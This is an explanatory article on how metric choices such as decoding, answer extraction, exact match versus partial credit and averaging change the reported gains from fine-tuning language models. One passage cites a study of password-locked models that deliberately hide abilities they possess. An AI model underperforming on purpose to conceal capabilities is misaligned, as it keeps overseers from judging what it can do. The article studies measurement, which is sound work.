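# How the choice of evaluation metric changes the reported gains from fine-tuning language models

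## What a reported gain measures

Fine-tuning is the further training of an already trained language model, usually on a narrower set of texts or tasks. Developers report its benefit as a gain, which is the score after fine-tuning minus the score before it, in percentage points unless they name another unit. The scores come from a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with an answer key. For example, GSM8K consists of grade-school arithmetic word problems, and MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions from dozens of school and university subjects. Each score depends on how the tester collects, reads and marks the answers, so a different procedure can shrink a gain or turn it into a loss even though both models are unchanged.

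The base model is the model before the fine-tuning under study. Often it comes straight from pretraining, where it learned only to continue text. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B continuing the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model names George W. Bush, then goes on to the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, answers in two sentences and stops. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) produces such changes by training the model to imitate example answers token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one). Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced, provides no answers to imitate. The model writes its own answer, a program checks it, and the model receives a fixed reward if the answer is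 correct and zero otherwise. A base model may already have been fine-tuned before the study begins. *Entropy Regularization* (2026), which compares two ways of doing SFT, starts from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a model its makers had already tuned to follow instructions.

### Four choices inside a metric

A phrase like "accuracy on GSM8K" leaves four choices unstated: how to sample the answers, how to extract the final answer from the text, how to score it, and how to average over the questions. These are separate settings in lm-evaluation-harness, a widely used program for running benchmarks. According to its *Concepts & Architecture*, the program filters the model's text, scores it, reduces repeated answers to one value per question, and combines those values into a single number.

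A reported gain depends partly on how the model's answers are generated. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so it gives one answer per question. Random sampling draws tokens in proportion to their probabilities, adjusted by a setting called temperature, so it can give many. If the base model solves a problem in 60% of samples and the fine-tuned model in 90%, but the greedy answer is right for both, the gain on that problem is zero with greedy decoding and 30 points with sampling. *Entropy Regularization* adds a penalty to ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT) that makes the model's output less varied. On GSM8K, under the same training setup, the gain over SFT without the penalty is 9.04 points with greedy decoding and 19.00 points with sampling at temperature 0.8. Neither figure is simply the true gain.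 The penalty concentrates probability on fewer answers, much as a lower temperature would, and the paper concedes that a comparison at one fixed temperature cannot separate this concentration from a real drop in wrong answers.

Greedy decoding also has problems. In *Training-Free Prompt Selection for Efficient Reinforcement Learning With Partial Rollouts* (2026), greedy and sampled averages are within 1.7 points of each other for Qwen2.5-Math but 12 to 18 points apart for DeepSeek-R1-Distill, because greedy decoding drives that model into endless repetition. Limits on answer length also affect scores. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) ran Qwen3-8B on GSM8K under different limits. At 256 tokens, 59.2% of the answers were cut off and the score was 51.55%; at 1,024 tokens, almost none were cut off and the score was 93.18%. Training that only shortened the model's working could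 gain much of that difference under the tighter limit.

A tester who draws several answers per question can average their scores, take a majority vote, or count the question as solved if any answer is right, as in pass@k. By default, lm-evaluation-harness scores only the first answer, even when the user has asked for 64, according to its *Scoring & Metrics*. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns evaluators that the choice of method "affects what is being measured". The network's ten members include the United States, Japan and the European Union, so this is about as close to an official position as the field has.

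Next, a program called an answer extractor has to find the final answer in the model's text. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) scores one set of outputs on ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test, with two extractors and finds a gain from RLVR of 30.6 points with one and 9.8 with the other. The choice of extractor can also change the sign of the difference. *vSkipper* (2026) compares a modified model with its base on GSM8K and finds a difference of −5.53 points with one standard extraction rule and +5.31 with another.

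Multiple-choice tests can be scored without parsing any text, by comparing the probabilities that the model assigns to the answer options. Lambert, in *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, describes this as the standard for models fresh from pretraining, which could not always answer in a clean format, whereas testers of fine-tuned models have mostly let them write an answer since about 2024. A gain calculated from one score of each kind therefore reflects the change in procedure as well as the change in model. In Verma's runs on MMLU, the same Qwen3-14B weights scored 77.20% when the model wrote its answers and 21.10% when the scorer took the probability of each letter at a position where, given the prompt's format, the model was not about to write one.

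Crediting rules determine whether an answer can earn partial credit. Suppose the key is 384, the base model answers 119 and the fine-tuned model answers 374. Exact match gives both answers zero. A rule that credits each correct digit in its place gives the base model zero and the fine-tuned model two thirds, a gain of 67 points on that item. Scoring rules must also cover outputs in which the extractor can't find an answer. Under Inspect's *Scoring Policy*, the rule book of an evaluation program from the UK AI Security Institute, output in the wrong format counts as incorrect and stays in the denominator. This is defensible, since users do ask for specific formats, but the score then combines failures to follow the format with failures to know the answer.

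The last choice is how to average. Most scores weight every item equally. Inspect's *Scoring Metrics* describes an alternative that computes accuracy within each group of items and then averages the results, so that a group of ten counts as much as a group of a thousand. Balanced accuracy does the same for the classes in a classification task.

The prompt is not part of the metric, but it can change a score just as much. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) found that changing details of the prompt could move one model's score on one task from 30% to 80%. Verma saw a similar spread in a newer model, Qwen3-8B, whose MMLU score ranged from 35.8% to 69.8% depending on the order of the same five worked examples in the prompt.

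### One set of answers, three gains

The invented test below has four arithmetic items and six yes/no items. The prompt asks the model to finish with "Answer:" and its answer.

| Item | Key | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 + 25 | 42 | The sum is 42. | Answer: 42 |
| 9 × 8 | 72 | The product is 72. | Answer: 72 |
| 53 − 18 | 35 | The difference is 35. | Answer: 35 |
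| 6 × 14 | 84 | The product is 74. | Answer: 84 |
| Is 24 divisible by 3? | yes | Answer: yes | Answer: yes |
| Is 51 divisible by 3? | yes | Answer: no | Answer: yes |
| Is 57 divisible by 3? | yes | Answer: yes | Answer: yes |
| Is 87 divisible by 3? | yes | Answer: no | Answer: yes |
| Is 31 divisible by 3? | no | Answer: no | Answer: yes |
| Is 43 divisible by 3? | no | Answer: no | Answer: yes |

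Strict scoring counts an answer only if it is in the requested format. Under this rule, the base model scores 4 out of 10 and the fine-tuned model scores 8 out of 10, a gain of 40 percentage points.

Lenient scoring also accepts a correct answer elsewhere in the text. This raises the base model's score to 7 of 10, because three of the sums previously marked wrong were correct. The gain from fine-tuning falls to 10 points.

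The third metric keeps the lenient reading but averages the scores on three groups: the arithmetic items, the items whose key is "yes" and the items whose key is "no". Before fine-tuning, the model scores 75%, 50% and 100% on these groups, which averages to 75%. Afterwards it scores 100%, 100% and 0%, which averages to 66.7%, a loss of 8.3 points.

All three figures are correct. The 40 points may well matter to someone who feeds the output into another program. But the model now answers "yes" to every yes/no item, which is important to anyone who wants to know whether it can tell multiples of 3 from other numbers. The first two metrics don't show this because the yes/no items contribute 4 correct answers both before and after fine-tuning.

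### Points, relative gain and error reduction

Even with the metric fixed, one gain has several sizes. A rise from 50% to 75% is a gain of 25 percentage points. It is also a relative rise of 50%, since 25 is half of 50, and it removes half of the errors, since the share of wrong answers falls from 50% to 25%. With *b* for the score before and *a* for the score after, both as percentages, the three quantities are:

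- gain in points: *a* − *b*
- relative gain: (*a* − *b*) ÷ *b*
- error reduction: (*a* − *b*) ÷ (100 − *b*)

The same gain in points looks larger as a relative gain when the base model is weak, and larger as an error reduction when the base model is strong. For example, a 4-point gain from 4% to 8% doubles the score and removes about 4% of the errors. A 4-point gain from 92% to 96% raises the score by about 4% and removes half of the errors.

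How a gain is expressed also affects comparisons between metrics. *Entropy Regularization* describes its gains as roughly twice as large under sampling as under greedy decoding, which is correct for GSM8K in percentage points (19.00 against 9.04). But the sampled score starts lower, at 38.25% against 49.12%, so the sampled gain is 2.7 times the greedy gain in relative terms and only 1.7 times in the share of errors removed. Readers can't tell which quantity a bare "%" refers to. Verma avoids this problem by using "percentage points" for differences between percentages and "percent" for relative changes.

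### What may lie behind a gain

Besides the size of a gain, people often want to know whether fine-tuning taught the model something or brought out an ability it already had. Bringing out an existing ability, by prompting or by light training, is called elicitation. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model *exhibits* a capability if it gives high-quality responses across a representative set of inputs for the task. It *possesses* the capability if it exhibits it under some "reasonable" prompt, meaning one that does not itself supply the capability. For translating single words from French to English, a prompt that tells the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but one that contains a French–English dictionary is not.

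Greenblatt and colleagues call this account informal, and it leaves some cases unclear. It is hard to show that a model lacks a capability, because a better, undiscovered prompt may exist. The definition deliberately excludes abilities that appear only after easy fine-tuning, so a gain from fine-tuning does not by itself show that the model possessed the ability in their sense. It also sets no threshold for "high-quality". In their own experiments, on models with deliberately hidden abilities, they count a problem as solved if the greedy answer is correct. A model that solved every problem in one sample out of five might exhibit almost no ability by that measure. The International Network defines elicitation even more loosely, as including "unlocking or enhancing" a model's abilities, and enhancing an ability is hard to distinguish from teaching it.

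Lambert's book offers what he calls the elicitation interpretation of post-training, in which further training extracts and amplifies valuable behaviours in the base model. He does not think this makes the change superficial, since base models trained on mathematics with reinforcement learning then score higher on a range of reasoning tests. But that evidence consists of gains, and a gain may reflect a learned answer format, a shifted preference among labels, greater reliability on problems the model already solved some of the time, or newly solved problems.

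Format is the easiest of these to detect. In *Fine-tuning Multi-modal LLMs with ART* (2026), the small model LFM2-VL-1.6B scored 21.0% on GSM8K under strict scoring and 63.5% under lenient scoring before tuning. After tuning by any of three methods, its lenient score was between 62.9% and 64.6%, so the training had taught that model little besides where to put the answer. Another small model, Qwen2-VL-2B-Instruct, improved by 8.3 points under lenient scoring in the same experiments, so the share of a gain that comes from format has to be measured for each model.

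On the yes/no items in the invented test, the model's preference between labels shifted. If most of the correct answers are "yes", a model can raise its accuracy by outputting "yes" more often, without getting better at distinguishing items whose answer is "yes" from those whose answer is "no".

Showing that a gain comes from greater reliability requires sampling each problem repeatedly. Suppose the base model solves each of ten problems in 3 samples out of 10 and the fine-tuned model in 8 out of 10. The average score rises by 50 percentage points, although both models can solve every problem. *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* (2025) reports a similar result for Qwen3-4B and a version of it trained by reinforcement learning, on problems from the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition. With one attempt per problem, the trained model was clearly ahead. When the base model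 had many attempts at each of several temperatures, it failed on three problems, the same number as the trained model, though the two sets of three differed slightly.

The remaining case is newly solved problems, which are what most people mean by a new ability. They are hard to distinguish from gains in reliability, because a model that fails in every sample may still be able to solve the problem. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts on average has an 88% chance of failing 128 times in a row.

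A single gain can also have several sources. In *Steepest Paths First*, Lin, Fang and Yan (2026) trained Qwen3-0.6B with RLVR on competition mathematics, then restored only the part of the weight change that lay along six directions. They had estimated these directions from the base model's own outputs, without answers or rewards. That part alone reproduced 15.7 points, about 60% of the gain, and nearly all of the growth in answer length. They interpret it as training bringing out the model's existing tendency to work at greater length, and the remaining 8.3 to 11.7 points as further learning. However, splitting the weight change in this way does not show which problems the model could never have solved before training.

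## Exact match and the program that reads the answer

Exact match gives a question a score of 1 if *E*(*y*) = *k* and 0 otherwise, where *y* is the model's text, *k* is the key and *E*(*y*) is the answer that the extractor finds in the text. Accuracy is the average of these scores over all questions. An answer with one wrong digit scores 0, the same as an empty output, which partial credit is designed to change.

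Testers also have to decide what "equals" means, since "1,250" and "$1250" are different strings. Most normalise both answers before comparing them. Lyu strips dollar signs, spaces, a final full stop, percent signs and thousands separators, then compares numbers as numbers. *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026), which tests models on Indian financial regulations, goes much further. Its scorer ignores case and punctuation, and if the answers still differ, accepts a fuzzy match between their words or an identical set of numbers. Under the number rule, "rose from 5% to 8%" would match "fell from 8% to 5%". The paper calls accuracy under this procedure "strict", so readers can tell little from the label alone about how forgiving a scorer is.

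The table shows how three versions of exact match treat the same answers.

| Extracted answer | Key | Identical text | Commas and dollar signs removed | Then compared as numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 384 | 384 | correct | correct | correct |
| $1,250 | 1250 | wrong | correct | correct |
| 12.0 | 12 | wrong | wrong | correct |
| 3,5 (Greek for 3.5) | 35 | wrong | correct | correct |

In the last row, normalisation turns a wrong answer into a correct one. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, found this fault in their own scorer after using it on several models fine-tuned to reason in Greek. Greek uses a comma for decimals and a full stop for thousands, but the scorer read 17.500 as seventeen and a half. As a result, it marked five correct answers from one fine-tuned model wrong, which lowered the model's mathematics score by 0.45 points. The error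 is small, but it penalises a model for writing numbers the way Greek readers expect.

### Extraction rate and accuracy

The extractor must find an answer before it can be compared with the reference. *Where KV-Cache Error Lives in Looped Language Models* (2026) uses two common rules for extracting GSM8K answers. The strict rule requires the phrase "The answer is" followed by a number, and the flexible rule takes the last number in the text. The strict rule found no match in 266 of the unmodified model's test outputs, while the flexible rule found a match in every output.

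However, a looser rule can produce a lower score. The last number, for example, may be an intermediate result or a quantity copied from the question. *zip2zip++* (2026) reports a 14-billion-parameter model that scores 49% on GSM8K by the last-number rule and 66% by the strict rule. A combined rule, which takes the number after the requested marker if there is one and the last number otherwise, gives 70%. Verma scored the same Qwen3-8B outputs with three extractors. The last-number rule gave 90.37%, a rule that required four hash marks before the number gave 87.87%, and a loose search for answer phrases and equals signs gave 54.59%.

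The extraction rate is the share of a model's outputs in which the extractor finds any answer. Suppose it finds one in *M* of *N* outputs, and *C* of those are correct. Since *C*/*N* = (*M*/*N*) × (*C*/*M*),

accuracy = extraction rate × accuracy among extracted answers.

Training can change either factor. Lyu did two pilot runs, each comparing a base model with a version trained by RLVR. They show how much the extraction rate alone can change a score.

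| Model and test | Extraction rate | Accuracy among extracted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MMLU, before | 54.8% | 55.8% | 30.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MMLU, after | 75.8% | 56.7% | 43.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B on ARC-Challenge and MMLU, before | 80% | 73.8% | 59% |
| Llama-3.1-8B on ARC-Challenge and MMLU, after | 53% | 75.5% | 40% |

The Qwen model gained 12.4 points and the Llama model lost 19, but accuracy among the extracted answers hardly changed for either. The Qwen model gained because it stated an answer more often after fine-tuning, and the Llama model lost because its answers appeared in places the extractor did not search.

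Accuracy among extracted answers is also an imperfect measure of ability. If the base model leaves out its answer mostly on hard questions, the extracted answers come mostly from easier ones. Training the model to answer every question could then lower this accuracy even if it solves the same questions as before.

An extractor that drops unreadable outputs from the denominator can inflate the score of a model that gives no answer to hard questions. *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination* (2026) counts these outputs as wrong, as Inspect does, because otherwise models would be scored on different sets of questions. The choice hardly mattered in that study because the extractor found an answer in at least 695 of 697 outputs. The best fine-tuned model scored 79.8% either way.

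### Gains on arithmetic word problems

In *Learned Reporting Preferences in RLVR Can Conflict with the Current Request*, Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026) measured how much of a gain on GSM8K comes from the position of the answer. They ran 100 steps of RLVR on small models that already followed instructions. The prompt asked for the final answer after four hash marks (####), and the reward required the correct number there. They tested the models before and after training on the same 1,319 test problems, with the same prompt and sampling settings.

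Their strict extractor takes the first number after the hash marks. Their lenient extractor takes the same number if there is one and otherwise falls back on the last number in the text. Let *S*₀ and *S*₁ be the strict scores before and after training, and *L*₀ and *L*₁ the lenient ones. Then

*S*₁ − *S*₀ = [(*L*₀ − *S*₀) − (*L*₁ − *S*₁)] + (*L*₁ − *L*₀).

The part in square brackets is the format gain, the amount by which training narrows the gap between lenient and strict scores. It disappears when one extractor reads both models' stated answers in the same way. The rest of the reported gain is the lenient gain.

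Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 11.1% before training under strict scoring and 70.7% under lenient scoring, a gap of 59.7 points. After training it scored 75.4% under both. The strict gain of 64.3 points therefore consists of 59.7 points of format gain and 4.6 points of lenient gain. The table gives the same split for the other models, in percentage points; small mismatches come from rounding.

| Model | Strict before | Strict after | Strict gain | Format gain | Lenient gain |
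|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 11.1 | 75.4 | 64.3 | 59.7 | 4.6 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 10.2 | 41.5 | 31.3 | 26.2 | 5.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77.7 | 91.6 | 13.9 | 14.1 | −0.2 |
| OLMo-2-7B, run 1 | 65.6 | 85.4 | 19.9 | 15.8 | 4.1 |
| OLMo-2-7B, run 2 | 65.6 | 85.1 | 19.5 | 15.8 | 3.7 |
| OLMo-2-7B, run 3 | 65.6 | 86.1 | 20.5 | 15.8 | 4.7 |

Changing the prompt can also produce much of the format gain without training. Chang and colleagues raised the untrained Qwen2.5-1.5B's strict score from 11.1% to 54.4% by rewording the prompt, and to 55.5% with a prompt that included one worked example. The model's lenient score stayed at 70.7% with the new wording and fell to 68.7% with the example. The prompt changes affected where the model wrote its answer far more than how often the answer was right.

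On a fresh set of 500 sums with two to four operations, training raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's score with greedy decoding from 1.0% to 98.8% under strict scoring, but only from 98.4% to 98.8% under lenient scoring. Someone who saw only the strict scores might conclude that the model had learned arithmetic from scratch.

The OLMo-2 results are evidence against the opposite conclusion, that RLVR teaches only format. All three training runs still gained about 4 points under lenient scoring, and they gained 3.5 to 4.4 points when scored with Math-Verify, a separate program for checking mathematical answers. With greedy decoding, the gains under lenient scoring were smaller, between 1.8 and 3.2 points, so part of the improvement may be that the model has become more reliable when it samples its answers.

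Chang and colleagues also tested two other rewards. When they rewarded correct answers anywhere in the response, the average strict gain of Qwen2.5-1.5B over three runs fell from 62.7 to 7.3 points, although single runs ranged from a loss of 10.4 points to a gain of 21.9. When they asked for and rewarded a LaTeX box, as in `\boxed{42}`, the strict gain was 6.9 points, compared with 69.1 when they used hash marks. The Qwen model already tended to box its answers, so it had little format left to learn. SmolLM2 was poor at both formats and gained about 30 points with each.

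Lenient scoring can also make mistakes, since the last number in a text may not be the model's final answer. Chang and colleagues therefore had two annotators read 625 of the outputs. The annotators first recorded each output's final answer without seeing the key, then judged whether it was correct. By their judgments, Qwen2.5-1.5B gained between 2.1 and 4.8 points in correct answers, depending on how the unclear cases are counted. The gain of 4.6 points under lenient scoring falls within that range.

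This check gives strong evidence that strict scoring exaggerates the gain from fine-tuning, but it measures the remaining gain much less precisely. After allowing for sampling error, the strict gain exceeds the human-judged gain by at least 33.9 points for Qwen2.5-1.5B and at least 7.1 points for SmolLM2. But the 95% interval for the Qwen model's human-judged gain runs from −27.2 to +30.4 points, so the annotations don't establish that its answers improved. The annotators read no OLMo-2 outputs, and they judged only final answers, not the reasoning.

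A format gain can also be only part of a small improvement. *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) divides 4,499 mathematics problems by whether the base model had boxed an answer. On the 3,831 problems where it had, training lowered the total score by 0.24 points. The whole gain came from the other 668 problems, which added 2.75 points under strict scoring and 1.49 points, about half as much, when the scorer also accepted unboxed answers.

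### Gains on multiple-choice tests

Lyu asks the same question about multiple-choice tests, using models that other groups had trained with rewards for mathematics and then released. Because of that training, a gain on MMLU or ARC-Challenge looks like evidence that mathematical training improves performance outside mathematics. Lyu generated outputs from each base model and its trained version, scored them with extractors copied from public code, and then rescored the same outputs with one fixed extractor.

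The fixed extractor looks for a letter in these forms, in order: inside a box, after "the answer is", after "Answer:", alone on a line, and after "option" or "choice". It uses the first form on this list that appears anywhere in the text and takes the last instance of it. If it finds none, the answer counts as wrong for either model.

On one ARC-Challenge question about a runner's average speed, Qwen2.5-7B names option B in an ordinary sentence, while the model trained from it puts the letter in a box. Both are right, but an extractor that reads only boxed answers credits only the trained model. This explains most of the difference between the two ARC-Challenge gains mentioned earlier, 30.6 points with the box-only extractor and 9.8 with the fixed one. The 20.8-point difference, or 68% of the reported gain, is format gain.

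Lyu pooled 46 comparisons from four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models on MMLU, MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) and ARC-Challenge. The average gain was 22.5 points with the public extractors but 4.0 points with the fixed extractor. By this measure, 82% of the reported gain was format gain. The base models stated most of their answers in ordinary sentences, and training moved many of those answers into boxes. On free-form mathematics, where both the base and the trained models already boxed nearly all their answers, the format gain with the box-only extractors was close to zero.

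Lyu wrote the fixed extractor, so its rules could have affected the result. To check this, two language models read 2,720 of the outputs without being given the answer key or the name of the model that wrote each one, and a third decided the cases where they differed. The format share from these readings was 77%. The readings matched the extractor's on 98.6% of the outputs in which it had found a letter. They also included answers it had missed, and these were more often correct in the trained models' outputs. The sample is too small to show whether the difference between 77% and 82% is real, and no person has read the outputs.

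The public extractors also gave different results. Across all models, tests and prompts, the largest and smallest gains reported for the same outputs differed by a median of 15 points. On the ARC-Challenge outputs with the 30.6-point gain, the extractor that comes with Qwen2.5-Math, which also accepts letters outside a box, gave a gain of 1.0 point. Another public extractor, which looks for a line starting with "Answer:", gave a loss of 1.8 points. Even the fixed extractor's gain of 9.8 points is probably too high. On a sample of 80 of these questions, the language-model readers rated both models 90% accurate, while the fixed extractor gave a gain of 7.5 points.

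The 82% figure has a narrow scope. Nearly all of the gain behind it comes from extractors that check the box first. When Lyu used only the more permissive Qwen2.5-Math extractor, the format share fell to 56%. The figure also covers only comparisons with a clearly positive reported gain. Including every comparison with a nonzero reported gain lowered the share to 75%.

The format share also depends on the prompt. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MMLU, it was 86% to 88% under the study's two main prompts and 31% in a pilot with a different one. In the pilot, which is the run in the table above, the base model often stated no answer at all. Most of the gain came from the model answering more often after training. The format share does not count that as format, even though accuracy among the extracted answers was almost the same before and after training.

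The result also did not hold for the only larger pair of models that had a gain to divide. For Qwen2.5-32B and a version trained by a different group, the format share was 2.1%, with a 95% interval from −18.5% to 19.9%. The larger base model boxed its answers when asked, and the trained version rarely used a box without being asked, so training had not moved the answers in the same way. Before generating these outputs, Lyu had stated that a share below 40% would limit the main result to models of 7 billion parameters or fewer. A single pair is not enough to tell whether size, training method or base model made the difference.

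Lyu did not reproduce any published gain. The developers of the trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B reported a gain of 18.6 points on MMLU. On Lyu's outputs for the same pair of models, with a prompt that asks for a box, the change is +31.8 points with a box-only extractor, +3.8 with the fixed extractor and −12.2 with the Qwen2.5-Math extractor. But the developers used their own prompt and sampling settings, so these figures can't be used to determine how much of the published gain came from format. In 18 recent releases, Lyu found that 13 of 17 multiple-choice results came from extracting answers from generated text. Any of these 13 could include a format gain of unknown size.

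### Faulty scorers and low baselines

An extractor can also favour a fine-tuned model because the base model writes more. Kirouane and Petrocheilos prompted models to give the chosen letter on a final line, but their first scorer searched the whole response and took the last option mentioned. If a model gave the right letter and then explained why the others were wrong, the scorer took one of the rejected letters as its answer. On one set of questions, this gave the fine-tuned model a 29.8-point advantage over the base model. The advantage disappeared when the scorer read the requested line first.

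The same study shows that format can make a score understate a model's ability as well as inflate a gain. Its fine-tuned Qwen model scored 83.3% on Greek mathematics, 9.6 points below the base model's 92.9%. The fine-tuned model left out the requested answer line on 18.2% of these questions, and the base model on 3.3%. Among responses that contained the line, the fine-tuned model scored 95.8% and the base model 96.0%. On common-sense questions, counting only such responses reduced the loss from 6.6 to 4.0 points, so format does not account for all of that loss.

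Chandak, Goel and Prabhu's 2025 essay *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims* examined seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning and found that most reported lower scores for the base model than other evaluations had. The likely causes it lists include answer formats, parsing, sampling temperature, limits on output length and the lack of worked examples in the prompt. In several cases the trained model scored lower than the base model had in other evaluations.

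One of the seven, *Spurious Rewards* (2025) by Shao, Li and colleagues, reports that before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 49% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Chandak and colleagues cite 64.3% for the same baseline. Training with random rewards added 21.4 points, raising the score from 49% to about 70%. Measured from 64.3%, the gain would be only about 6 points.

That subtraction assumes that a better evaluation would raise only the base model's score. A commenter on the essay's LessWrong summary pointed out that it might raise both models' scores equally, in which case the gain would stay the same. The essay's writers agreed that all the models should ideally go through one evaluation, but said that, as far as they knew, the papers had not released their trained models. Their comparison is good evidence that the baselines were unreliable, but weaker evidence about the size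 of the true gains. Lyu's method avoids this objection by re-scoring stored outputs from both models.

Shao and colleagues also tried rewarding the model for writing any boxed expression, correct or not, which seems to isolate the effect of format. According to Lyu, this raised its MATH-500 score by 13.8 points, about half the gain from rewarding correct answers. Chandak and colleagues quote gains of 16.4 points for boxed expressions and 28.8 for correct answers.

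Random rewards, which gave the model no reason to prefer boxes, raised the score even more than the format reward did, so we can't conclude that half of an ordinary RLVR gain is format gain. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews three competing explanations. The training method's limit on each update may strengthen the model's existing habits, such as working through a problem in code. The model may have seen the test before, since it could reconstruct 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given 60% of each, against 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Or the outcome may depend on how strong the model is to begin with. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) favours the second explanation, and proposes that uninformative rewards, including rewards for format alone, lead the model to retrieve stored answers. A format reward can thus change more than format, and measuring the format gain still requires scoring both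 models' outputs with the same extractor.

### Whether following a format is an improvement

Defenders of strict scoring can reply that a format gain is a real gain, because Qwen2.5-1.5B did improve from 11% to 75% for a program that reads only the number after the hash marks. Larger models have format problems too. *The IOL-AI Challenge* (2026), a competition based on linguistics puzzles, compares answers with the key by position, so one missing or shifted line can make a model lose credit for every later item in a row. Light repairs to the format raised one Claude Opus score from 61.0 to 75.1 and a GLM-5.2 score from 30.5 to 45.0. Training that made such repairs unnecessary would save users work.

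This reply is right about software that always requires the format used in training. It is less convincing as support for the claim that the model has become better at following instructions, because Chang and colleagues found that training on one format often made a model fail to use another when asked. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B put a number after the hash marks in 95.5% of its answers when asked to. After five separate training runs on boxed answers, the rates were 60.1%, 25.6%, 98.0%, 59.5% and 21.1%. In the four runs that got worse, nearly every answer without the hash marks had a box instead. The same four also got worse when the request was worded in two other ways. Testing only with requests for boxes would have missed this, since all five models still boxed almost every answer on request.

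Supervised fine-tuning can produce the same rigidity. Chang and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B on the same worked solutions, which ended with hash marks for one copy and a box for the other. The copy trained on hash marks scored about 54% under strict scoring when asked for hash marks and zero when asked for a box. In both copies, the lenient score fell from about 70% to about 55%. The untrained model's strict score for hash marks was 11% on the full test, so that measure would have shown a large gain for a model that had become worse at solving the problems.

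The habit can turn a correct answer into a wrong one. GSM8K answers are mostly plain whole numbers, and Qwen2.5-7B, trained to put them after hash marks, carried the pattern over to MATH-500. In one response it correctly derived and boxed −50, then wrote 50 after the hash marks. In another it boxed 6 + 9i, then wrote 69. On the 320 problems whose answers were zero or a positive whole number, one training run raised the number of correct answers after the hash marks from 178 to 246. On the other 180, the number fell from 87 to 13. A lenient scorer that accepts the boxed value would miss this failure, so strict scoring here better reflects what a program would receive.

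Such conflicts are not inevitable. The models that Chang and colleagues trained on answers marked with hash marks still boxed their GSM8K answers on request at least 99.5% of the time. OLMo-2 followed more than 97% of requests for the data formats JSON and XML before this training, and it showed almost no conflict after training on either one. To find out whether a model has learned to follow format requests or only to repeat one format, a tester has to ask for a format that the training did not reward.

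## All-or-nothing scoring, partial credit and long answers

On long answers, exact match can shrink a gain or magnify it, because a single mistake anywhere spoils the whole answer.

Suppose an answer takes *L* steps, such as the digits of a sum or the lines of a calculation. If the model gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that every step is right is *p* multiplied by itself *L* times:

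probability of an exact match = *p*ᴸ.

Suppose fine-tuning raises *p* from 0.80 to 0.90. A rule that credits each correct step shows a gain of 10 points at every answer length, while the gain under exact match varies widely with length.

| Steps | Before | After | Gain in points | After ÷ before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 90.0% | 10.0 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 64.0% | 81.0% | 17.0 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 32.8% | 59.0% | 26.3 | 1.8 |
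| 10 | 10.7% | 34.9% | 24.1 | 3.2 |
| 20 | 1.2% | 12.2% | 11.0 | 10.5 |
| 50 | 0.001% | 0.5% | 0.5 | 361 |

The gain in points peaks at a middle length because a longer answer has more steps at which a corrected error can make the whole answer right, but is also more likely to have another step that is still wrong. For a small increase in *p*, the exact-match score rises by about *L* × *p*ᴸ⁻¹ times that increase. This is largest when *L* = −1 ÷ ln *p*, the length at which the model gets about 37% of its answers entirely right. When *p* rises from 0.80 to 0.90, the gain peaks between six and seven steps, at almost 27 points.

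The formula can also make steady progress look sudden. On ten-step problems, raising *p* from 0.5 to 0.6 adds half a point to the exact-match score. The next three increases of the same size add 2.2, 7.9 and 24.1 points, and the last, from 0.9 to 1.0, adds 65.1. Someone who tested the model at each stage might conclude that it did most of its learning in the final stage of training.

A gain that looks negligible on short problems can therefore matter a great deal on long ones, as *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) argues. Under the same formula, a model that gets 99% of steps right completes half of its 69-step problems. Raising its step accuracy to 99.5% doubles the length at which it completes half, to 138 steps.

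### When errors are correlated

Real errors are rarely independent. A model that misinterprets a problem, for example, may get every step wrong. In the extreme case, each answer is either entirely right or entirely wrong. A model that gets 80% of its steps right then gets 80% of its answers right, however long they are, and a rise to 90% adds 10 points under both all-or-nothing scoring and partial credit.

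Errors can also be spread across many answers. If every five-step answer contains exactly one mistake, 80% of the steps are right but none of the answers are. In general, if answers have *L* steps and step accuracy is *p*, the exact-match score can be anywhere from max(0, 1 − *L*(1 − *p*)) to *p*. Suppose fine-tuning raises step accuracy on five-step answers from 80% to 90%. The exact-match score could be anywhere from 0% to 80% before fine-tuning and from 50% to 90% afterwards. The change could therefore be anywhere from −30 to +90 points, so step accuracy alone doesn't show whether the exact-match score rose or fell.

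Some questions in Vietnam's school-leaving examination consist of four true/false statements. Judging zero, one, two, three or four of them correctly earns 0, 0.10, 0.25, 0.50 or 1.00 points, respectively. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) marked eight models by this rule in *Measuring the Partial-Credit Gap*. Qwen3.5-27B judged 92.6% of the statements correctly. If its errors had been independent, it would have earned full marks on 73.5% of the questions. It earned full marks on 81.0%, so its errors were clustered in fewer questions.

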